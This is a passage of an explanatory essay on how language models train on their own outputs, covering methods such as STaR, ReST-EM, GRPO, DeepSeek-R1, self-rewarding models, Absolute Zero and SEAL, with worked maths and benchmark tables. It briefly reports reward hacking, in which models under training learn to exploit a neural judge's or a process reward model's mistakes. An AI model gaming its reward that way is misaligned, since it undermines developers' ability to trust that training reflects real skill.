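The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The KL term again measures how far $q$ is from the model's policy, $\pi$. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the first term on the right is zero if $q$ gives probability only to responses the verifier accepts, and minus infinity otherwise. The right-hand side is therefore useful only when $q$ excludes every rejected response, and it then increases as $q$ gets closer to $\pi$.

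The method raises this lower bound in two alternating steps.

- The expectation step keeps the weights fixed and looks for the best $q$. The solution is the model's own policy with the wrong responses cut out and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Nobody has to calculate it, because sampling from the model and discarding the failures produces draws from exactly this distribution.
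- The maximisation step keeps $q$ fixed and changes the weights to bring the policy closer to it. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted samples.

If the model solves the baker's problem a quarter of the time, the expectation step multiplies the probability of each correct solution by four. The distance from $q$ to $\pi$ is then $\log 4$, about 1.39, so the bound is −1.39. This equals $\log 0.25$, the log of the model's chance of success, so anything that raises the bound must now raise that chance too. If fine-tuning halves the distance to 0.69, the model will solve the problem at least half the time.

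This guarantee assumes exact steps and covers only the training problems. Singh and colleagues sampled only 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each of the 2,342 in APPS, a set of programming tasks with tests. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they started training from the original model in every round. Continuing from the previous round's weights gave similar results on APPS but clearly worse ones on HumanEval, a programming test the model had not trained for.

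Most of the improvement came in the first round. On new MATH problems, PaLM 2-L, the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models, scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Singh and colleagues put the total gain at 6.34 percentage points. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped beyond supplying extra data. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score while accuracy on the training problems rose steadily. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting to a small set of tasks.

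They also fine-tuned two copies of the model on about 5,000 MATH problems, one with a single human solution to each problem and the other with a single correct solution from the model. The copy trained on the model's solutions did better. They suggest that this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would write itself, and so easier for it to learn from.

### Why imitating accepted samples is a form of reinforcement learning

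Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase its expected reward. If the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, the expected reward is just the probability $p$ of passing the check. The formula for its gradient appeared in the first section, and one more step splits it in two:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;\middle|\; y \text{ accepted}\right].$$

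The middle expression is the policy gradient, which reinforcement learning follows. The expectation on the right is the direction in which fine-tuning on accepted samples moves the weights. The two differ only by the factor $p$. In the baker's problem, both methods add up the directions for the two solutions out of eight that reached 27. Reinforcement learning then divides the sum by eight, while fine-tuning divides it by two.

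Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that STaR approximates a policy gradient, since a sample with a reward of zero adds nothing to the update, just as if it had been filtered out. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) also treats fine-tuning on a model's own correct outputs as an implicit form of reinforcement learning. A ban that covered reinforcement learning but exempted fine-tuning on filtered outputs, or the reverse, would therefore separate two procedures that can make the same change to the weights.

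The factor $p$ matters when there is more than one problem. The policy gradient gives little weight to a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. A program can instead sample until it has a fixed number of correct answers to each problem, then fine-tune on those. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this follows the gradient of $\log p$, which is $\nabla p / p$, so the rare success counts a hundred times as much as it would under the plain policy gradient.

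The match also depends on fresh samples, because after one small step the weights have changed and the old samples no longer come from the current policy. STaR and ReST-EM take many steps on the same batch before they sample again. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that a model trained on a fixed pool drawn from the original model can overfit to that pool. It adds that sampling this way is wasteful, because the improved model would pass the check more often. Fine-tuning on human solutions breaks the match altogether, because the model did not write them.

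Reinforcement learning can also make use of the failures. Section one showed that the directions for all sampled responses cancel on average, so subtracting the same number $b$ from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla p.$$

If $b$ is the average reward, correct responses get a positive score and wrong ones a negative score, so training makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. On average, the update points in the same direction as before, but it varies less from batch to batch.

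Negative scores can wreck a model if training keeps lowering the probability of old failures, because the logarithm of a probability falls toward minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes dropping the failures, as STaR and ReST-EM do, as a simple way to avoid this. Methods that keep the failures need another way to prevent it.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the program samples a group of $G$ responses and scores each one against the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its score, called the advantage, is

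$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. In the baker's problem, two of the eight solutions have a reward of 1 and the other six have 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight had been correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

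Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability when the program sampled it, so it starts at 1. Raising $\rho_i$ for a correct response increases the objective only until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and lowering it for a wrong response increases the objective only until it reaches $1-\varepsilon$. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. These two restraints make it safe to learn from wrong responses.

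Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. For large groups, GRPO multiplies $\nabla p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For problems the model rarely solves, this weight is between those of the plain policy gradient and imitation.

| Chance of solving the problem | Policy gradient | GRPO | Imitation, same number of accepted samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
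| 0.25 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

With groups of eight, though, 92% of the groups for the hardest problem in the table would contain no correct answer and so would contribute nothing.

GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less memory and computation than PPO, the older algorithm it simplifies. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. DeepSeek found that PPO nearly matched GRPO on mathematics after careful tuning, but still needed the extra memory and computation. Its researchers also argue that these predictions get harder as responses get longer, because a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO doesn't make these predictions, so it gives every token in a response the same score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often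 uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because each score depends entirely on comparison with the rest of the group.

When the rewards come from a mechanical verifier such as an answer key or a test suite, researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They prompted the model to give its reasoning first and its answer second, without advising it on how to reason. They rewarded it for correct answers, which they checked against a key or by running programs against tests, and separately for following the required layout.

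They left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to check automatically. They also chose not to use a neural network as a judge, because they had found that a model in large-scale training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving problems, which researchers call reward hacking.

The researchers tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. In the January 2025 preprint, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 sampled answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The version published in *Nature* later that year gives a higher single-attempt figure, 77.9%, which Nature Asia's press release repeats. Both versions report 95.9% on MATH-500,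 another set of mathematics problems.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly went back over its earlier steps and tried other approaches, although training did not reward this directly. In one solution midway through training, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and started the problem again. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and present it as behaviour that emerged from reinforcement learning alone.

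The base model's training data helps explain this result. According to DeepSeek's researchers, DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including much written reasoning, and on some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. They write that the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Researchers still dispute whether that counts as a new ability. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that the method requires "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources".

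### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages, combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on filtered samples.

1. DeepSeek collected a few thousand long solutions and fine-tuned the base model on them. To get them, the researchers sampled from R1-Zero, kept the responses that were correct and readable, and had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a more natural style.
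2. They ran GRPO on problems with checkable answers.
3. They sampled new solutions from this model and kept the good ones. They mixed these with examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, which made about 800,000 samples according to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Then they went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the mixture.
4. A second run of reinforcement learning used answer keys for reasoning problems and neural reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

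The third stage uses STaR's method on a far larger scale, including the restart from the original model. The second stage's reinforcement learning therefore affects the final model only through the solutions it helped produce.

The journal version reports scores after every stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares responses to general requests, and Aider-Polyglot tests the editing of computer code.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Aider-Polyglot |
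|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 12.2 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 25.6 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 87.6 | 53.3 |

After all four stages, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. The large gains were in general usefulness and coding. DeepSeek attributes the jump in code editing at stage 3 to the added programming and general data, so the filtered solutions account for only part of the improvement.

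R1's solutions also helped train other models. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, on reasoning that R1 had written, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. This was distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, rather than self-training. When DeepSeek instead ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a model of the same size, it reached only 47.0%, according to a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The comparison suggests that how much a model can gain from its own correct answers depends heavily on how good it was to begin with.

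### Two attempts that failed

DeepSeek also tried to get feedback on the intermediate steps, which would have given language models something like AlphaZero's target for every move. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* summarises the problems with one attempt, which used a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether a given step is correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scores.

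The other attempt was a Monte Carlo tree search over tokens. DeepSeek could not train a good enough equivalent of AlphaZero's value estimate for half-written text. Without one, the search did not produce better solutions for the model to imitate, so the search and the model did not keep improving each other.

These were early experiments at one company, and they don't show that tree search is useless for language. *DeepSearch* (2025) added it to the training of a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems rose by 1.25 percentage points over the previous best model of that size, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 51.77% to 53.65%. These gains are real but small, and they don't show whether tree search would be worth the extra computation in a model as large as R1.

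### How training moves search into the weights

The loops in this section still use a kind of search, since they sample repeatedly to find better outputs. If one attempt at the baker's problem succeeds a quarter of the time, eight attempts will include at least one success about 90% of the time, and it can be identified using the answer key. Fine-tuning on the successes makes the first attempt more likely to be right. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes this as learning from the best-of-$n$ policy, which samples $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Singh and colleagues regard expert iteration as their own procedure with tree search in place of plain sampling.

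AlphaZero can use its search in a real match because the search needs only the rules and the network, but picking the best of eight solutions requires an answer key, which nobody has for a new question. A program can take a vote among the samples instead. In the ReST-EM experiments, training built only part of the benefit of sampling into the weights. The untrained PaLM 2-L scored 44.02% on MATH with a vote among 64 samples. After three rounds of training, the model scored 41.9% with a single attempt and 48.82% with a vote among 64 samples.

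A long chain of thought is another kind of search, in which the model tries an approach, checks it, gives it up and tries something else within a single response. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where R1 reconsiders. Methods such as Tree of Thoughts instead use a separate program to run the search by calling the model many times. Tayal and colleagues point out that this leaves the model no better at the next problem.

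Suppose one of the eight attempts at the baker's problem works out 6 × 12 as 62 and reaches 17, then rechecks the multiplication and ends at 27. Its final answer matches the answer key, so if one other attempt is also correct, GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of +1.73. Training then makes the check more probable, but also makes the original slip slightly more probable, because the score doesn't distinguish between them. Over thousands of problems, slips usually lead to wrong answers and checks often lead to right ones, so training should favor checking over slips.

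While AlphaGo Zero's network stored the results of earlier searches, R1-Zero learned a way of searching and has to search again, at some length, for every new problem. Guo and colleagues report that R1 uses fewer tokens on easy problems than on hard ones, though it still sometimes overthinks simple questions. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes deliberately teaching models to search, as R1-Zero learned to do on its own, by applying STaR's cycle of sampling and checking to whole reasoning strategies as well as individual steps.

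### How widely developers use these loops

Developers of large commercial models were using filtered samples well before R1. According to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Meta took the best of many responses from the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chatbot model, and fine-tuned the smaller versions on them. A reward model chose the responses. R1's success then drew much more attention to mechanical verifiers. DeepSeek released the weights and described the method in detail, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential" in 2025 reinforcement learning research. Researchers still commonly studied GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 in May 2026, when *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used it to study how the difficulty of training problems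 affects what a model learns.

The evidence is weaker for the most capable models of 2026. Published research shows that these loops work at scale and that many groups have adopted them, but not how much OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rely on them in their current models, or how they divide training between imitation and reinforcement learning. These companies probably still use the loops, because they work so well wherever answers are easy to check.

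Many answers are hard to check. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was hardly better at it than the model it started from. The company planned to use rejection sampling for these tasks in later versions, or to run the tests in the background while training continued. It had no reliable verifier for writing, so it relied on examples prepared by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. A longer run would have given the model more opportunity to exploit the judge.

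## How much of the loop the model supplies

In R1-Zero's training, the model supplied the solutions and DeepSeek supplied almost everything else. Yang and colleagues would still call this self-improvement, because the loop is automated. To see how well the word "self" fits, it helps to list what a self-training loop needs:

1. tasks, such as board positions or school problems
2. attempted answers
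3. a verifier
4. an update rule, and the code that applies it to the weights
5. computing power
6. a decision to start the loop, to continue it and to stop it.

In every loop described so far, the model supplied the attempts. AlphaZero also supplied its own tasks through self-play, though only in the game DeepMind had chosen. In STaR and R1-Zero, the tasks and answer keys came from outside the model. Since 2024, researchers have built loops in which the model also supplies the verifier, the tasks or part of the update.

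### Self-rewarding language models

Requests such as "plan a week of meals" have no answer key. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model scores its own responses to such requests. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written requests and responses, and on 1,630 examples of how to judge a response. Each round then had four steps.

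1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new requests in the style of the human examples.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each request.
3. The same model scored each response out of 5, three times over, and the program averaged the scores.
4. The program paired the best response with the worst and trained the model on the pair with direct preference optimization.

The researchers had GPT-4 compare the model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of the comparisons before the first round, 15.38% after one and 20.44% after two. It also became a slightly better judge. Its scores agreed with human rankings of pairs of responses 78.7% of the time before the first round and 81.7% after the second.

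Human input improved the judging by more than this. The judging examples alone had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The researchers also wrote the scoring instructions, a checklist that adds one point for each of five qualities. An early version of the model reached 65.1% agreement with this checklist, but only 26.6% with a different five-point scale.

Longer responses may explain some of the higher win rate, because the average length more than doubled and judges tend to prefer longer responses. Accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems fell slightly, from 60.27% to 57.70%. Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge, and expect the gains to level off.

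One reason to expect this is that the judge may not improve as quickly as the responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a follow-up, Meta-Rewarding, which adds a meta-judge to rate the judge's evaluations and trains the judge on the results.

*J-Zero* (2026) is a stronger successor. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them and a judge scores the answers, and all three keep training. The judge learns from pairs of responses, not from its own scores. The researchers rank each pair in advance by how the responses were produced, assuming that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, and that an answer the solver built from smaller parts is better than one it wrote in one go. The judge's training therefore still depends on something the researchers supply. J-Zero beat the baselines by an average of 8.0 points on tasks without a mechanical check and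 4.2 points on tasks with one. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines got worse after two.

### A majority vote instead of an answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning needs no answer key, even on problems that do have a definite answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each problem and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model with GRPO as usual, rewarding the solutions that reached that answer.

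This would fail on the baker's problem. Three of the eight solutions ended at 37 and two at 27, so the program would reward the subtraction error and penalise the correct answer. If the next model imitated only the rewarded solutions, it would answer 37 every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer wins a growing share of the vote, and proposes checking answers with outside tools.

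The method nevertheless worked well in most of Zuo and colleagues' tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on the AIME 2024 questions without the answers, and its accuracy on those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, training on the vote worked almost as well as training on the real answers. The trained model can also become more accurate than the original model's vote, because the votes improve as its solutions do. In one experiment with a smaller model, the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt was more than 20 points higher than the original model's accuracy with a vote among 16 samples.

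Part of the explanation is that wrong answers to hard problems tend to be scattered, and a wrong solution correctly gets a zero unless it matches the answer that won the vote. At the start of the AIME run, the vote found the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. But roughly 87% of the model's solutions were wrong at that stage, so a program that gave every solution a zero would have been right about 87% of the time without teaching the model anything.

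The model also has to be capable enough at the start. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and by 16.8 on the hardest. A Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites further cases of collapse and notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when majority votes are reliable.

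### Absolute Zero

People wrote the AIME questions, so the vote replaces only the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes programming tasks and solves them, while a Python interpreter checks both. Each task leaves out either a program, its input or the resulting output, and the model has to supply the missing part from the other two.

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
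- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

The interpreter runs each proposed program to find the true output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results on two runs. The model then gets one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing useful ones. If $s$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the reward for proposing it is

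$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task earns 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and 0.875 if it solves it only once. A task the model always or never solves earns nothing, since the model can learn little from it. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

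They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder this way, and its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model in their table, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. On mathematics alone the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the loop contained only programming tasks. Larger models in the same family gained more. A version based on Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points and occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, which the researchers take as a reason to work on safer training.

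The "zero" in the title refers only to the data for this loop. The model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and the researchers chose the three types of task, the reward formula and the interpreter. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) goes further by starting from random weights. One model writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program, and another learns to predict the output. As the researchers used more computing power for the loop, the second model's predictions on natural data improved steadily, although neither model had trained on any. Cowsik and Dolev present this as a proof of concept.

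Outside material still seems to help. R-Zero is a similar system in which one model sets mathematics questions for another. *SPADE* (2026) reports that PasoDoble, a system that draws on a knowledge base of pretraining material, kept improving past the point where R-Zero levelled off.

### SEAL and changes to the update

A model can also influence the update itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model writes the material for its own fine-tuning, called a self-edit. Given a passage, the model writes a list of things that follow from it. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. An outer loop, which uses ReST-EM, samples several self-edits per passage, finds the one that leads to the best answers and trains the model to write more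 like it.

| What Qwen2.5-7B trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and material written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In a second experiment, on visual puzzles from ARC, the self-edits also specified how to create extra examples, the size of each training step and the number of passes through the data. The outer loop raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a small model could solve them with the best human-designed settings.

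SEAL's model never alters the training code, and it depends on questions and answers that came with each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write these questions itself. They also found that performance on earlier passages declined with successive self-edits. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but like SEAL, it limits self-edits to training data and settings and uses a fixed update rule.

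*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a method with no training step. An agent (a model that acts in an environment) examines its own hidden states, the numbers its network computes as it runs, and changes its weights directly. The reported edit is a small change to one layer that alters how replies begin and reduces runs of wasted steps. The researchers tried four sizes of model, and only the one with 27 billion weights found an edit that held up.

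### Who supplies each part

The table uses R1-Zero as the example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "People" includes data and programs that people prepared in advance.

| Loop | Tasks | Attempts | Verifier | Update rule and code | Computing power | Start, continue, stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Model, within one game | Model with search | Rules of the game | People | People | People |
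| STaR | People | Model | Answer key | People | People | People |
| R1-Zero | People | Model | Answer key or tests | People | People | People |
| Self-rewarding | Another model, from human examples | Model | Model, with human instructions | People | People | People, using Claude 2 |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | People | Model | Vote among the model's answers | People | People | People |
| Absolute Zero | Model, within three types | Model | Python interpreter | People | People | People |
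| SEAL | People | Model | Questions with known answers | Model chooses data and some settings | People | People |

Claude 2 appears because Yuan and colleagues used it to compare successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and decide when to stop training.

The model does not supply both the tasks and the verifier in any of these seven loops. But it does supply both in J-Zero and in Agent0, which *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes as generating its own tasks and training on majority votes.

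A loop is not necessarily more powerful when the model supplies more of it. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength with an entirely external verifier. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, ranked verifiers from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of itself, and observed that demonstrated improvement follows the same order. A ban that applied only when the model supplied most of the loop could therefore miss some of the strongest systems.

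### Which model counts as the "self"

The word "self" is also misleading for STaR, because the model that produces the outputs isn't the one that learns from them. Each round restarts from the original GPT-J, so no single set of weights trains itself. The loop in *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) also restarts from the original model, so only the dataset carries over from one round to the next.

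AlphaGo Zero's best earlier checkpoint generated the training games, and newer weights learned from them. R-Zero splits the work between two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) notes that R-Zero's main version trains the two separately, whereas Absolute Zero uses a single shared model for both jobs. R-Zero's solver therefore practises on questions written by a different set of weights.

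There are at least three ways to define the "self" in such cases.

- Same weights: training continues from the weights that produced the outputs.
- Same lineage: the model that produced the outputs and the model that learns from them descend from the same pretrained model.
- Same developer: one organisation trains both models.

Even the first definition needs some slack. The weights change with every training step, which is why GRPO needs the ratio $\rho$.

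| Source of the outputs, and the model that trains on them | Same weights | Same lineage | Same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's model, and the same model as training continues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| STaR's fine-tuned model, and the original GPT-J | No | Yes | Yes |
| One group's version of Qwen2.5-7B, and another group's version | No | Yes | No |
| The largest Llama 2-Chat, and the smaller versions | No | No | Yes |
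| A company's current model, and a successor it pretrains from scratch | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.1, and Qwen2.5-7B in the SEAL comparison | No | No | No |

The lineage definition fits researchers' usage best, since they call STaR self-taught. But it gives odd results. If one university trained its version of Qwen2.5-7B, a public model, on outputs from another university's version, that would count as self-training even if the two groups had never spoken. If a company used its current model to write most of the training data for a new one, pretrained from scratch, that would not count. Anyone worried about AI systems producing better AI systems would probably care more about the company's training than the university's.

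The developer definition includes that company, but it also includes ordinary distillation from a large model to a small one, which may produce nothing better than the large model. The definition is also hard to apply when companies divide the work. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's solutions, so either company could count as the developer of the resulting model.

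The SEAL results are a reason to doubt that the gain depends much on which model wrote the training material. With one passage at a time, GPT-4.1's material worked almost as well as the material Qwen had learned to write for itself. With 200 passages together, Qwen's own material had a clearer advantage, which fits Singh and colleagues' suggestion that a model learns more easily from text it might have written. None of the three definitions would count training Qwen on GPT-4.1's material as self-training, although the procedure for changing the weights was the same.

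### What people still supply

Agents can now do much of the work of training another model. PostTrainBench tests this ability by giving an agent a small pretrained model and a target such as competition mathematics or function calling (using outside software correctly). *G-CAST* (2026) describes the agent's job as building the whole pipeline, including data, rewards, training and evaluation. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), agents running on models such as GPT-5.4 did this for four small models from other developers.

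*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average score of 4.52 over seven tests for Qwen3-4B-Base. OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, raised this to 36.48. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scores 44.81. The agent's version did better than Alibaba's at function calling (93.5 against 84.0) but much worse on ArenaHard, a test of general requests (13.57 against 49.20).

These agents supply more of the loop, including most of the update code, than the model does in any row of the first table. But GPT-5.6 Sol's weights stay the same while Qwen's improve, so this is not self-training under any of the three definitions. People also choose the model, the target and the limit on computing power. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests agents on one part of this work, writing training data for a designated model.

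None of the systems described here obtains its own computing power or decides whether its training should begin, continue or end, though ambitious paper titles can suggest otherwise. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), models learn to write advice for their own later attempts, but an outside verifier scores the advice, the program resets it periodically, and every run happens in a sandbox with no access to external systems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) defines a level of autonomy at which rewards, tasks, environments and the model all adapt to one another, but does not require a system at that level to control its computing power or decide when to stop.

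Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly all the papers they surveyed, with an automatic signal driving the improvement while people audit the results and control deployment. People also choose which problems are worth working on. The survey cites Anthropic's report that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code, while the choice of research direction remained a bottleneck. Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders know the leading companies' practices only from what those companies publish, so loops that depend less on people may already exist.

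## Whether the loop adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. With a few hundred tries at each problem, the model might have found many of the same answers before training. In that case, the loop would have made an existing ability reliable without adding a new one. Researchers have disputed since 2025 how far this is true.

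### Counting many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the measure shows which problems a model can solve at all, however rarely.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 70 of them 90% of the time and the other 30 never. (These figures are invented and exaggerate the effect.)

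| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 63.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 70.0% |
| 24 | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 70.0% |

On a single attempt, the trained model is more than twelve times as accurate. From 24 attempts upward, the base model solves more problems.

In a real test nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ samples includes a correct one:

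$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For the baker's problem, with two correct solutions out of eight, this gives 0.79 for four attempts. Putting $p = 0.25$ into the first formula would give 0.68. That shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

### The base model overtakes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern. It compared base models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better on one attempt at mathematics, programming and problems with images, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds.

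In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

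Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. The loss is far smaller than in the invented example. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so some of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model.

The base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming tasks, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of these.

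A model given hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by guessing. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all of its tests.

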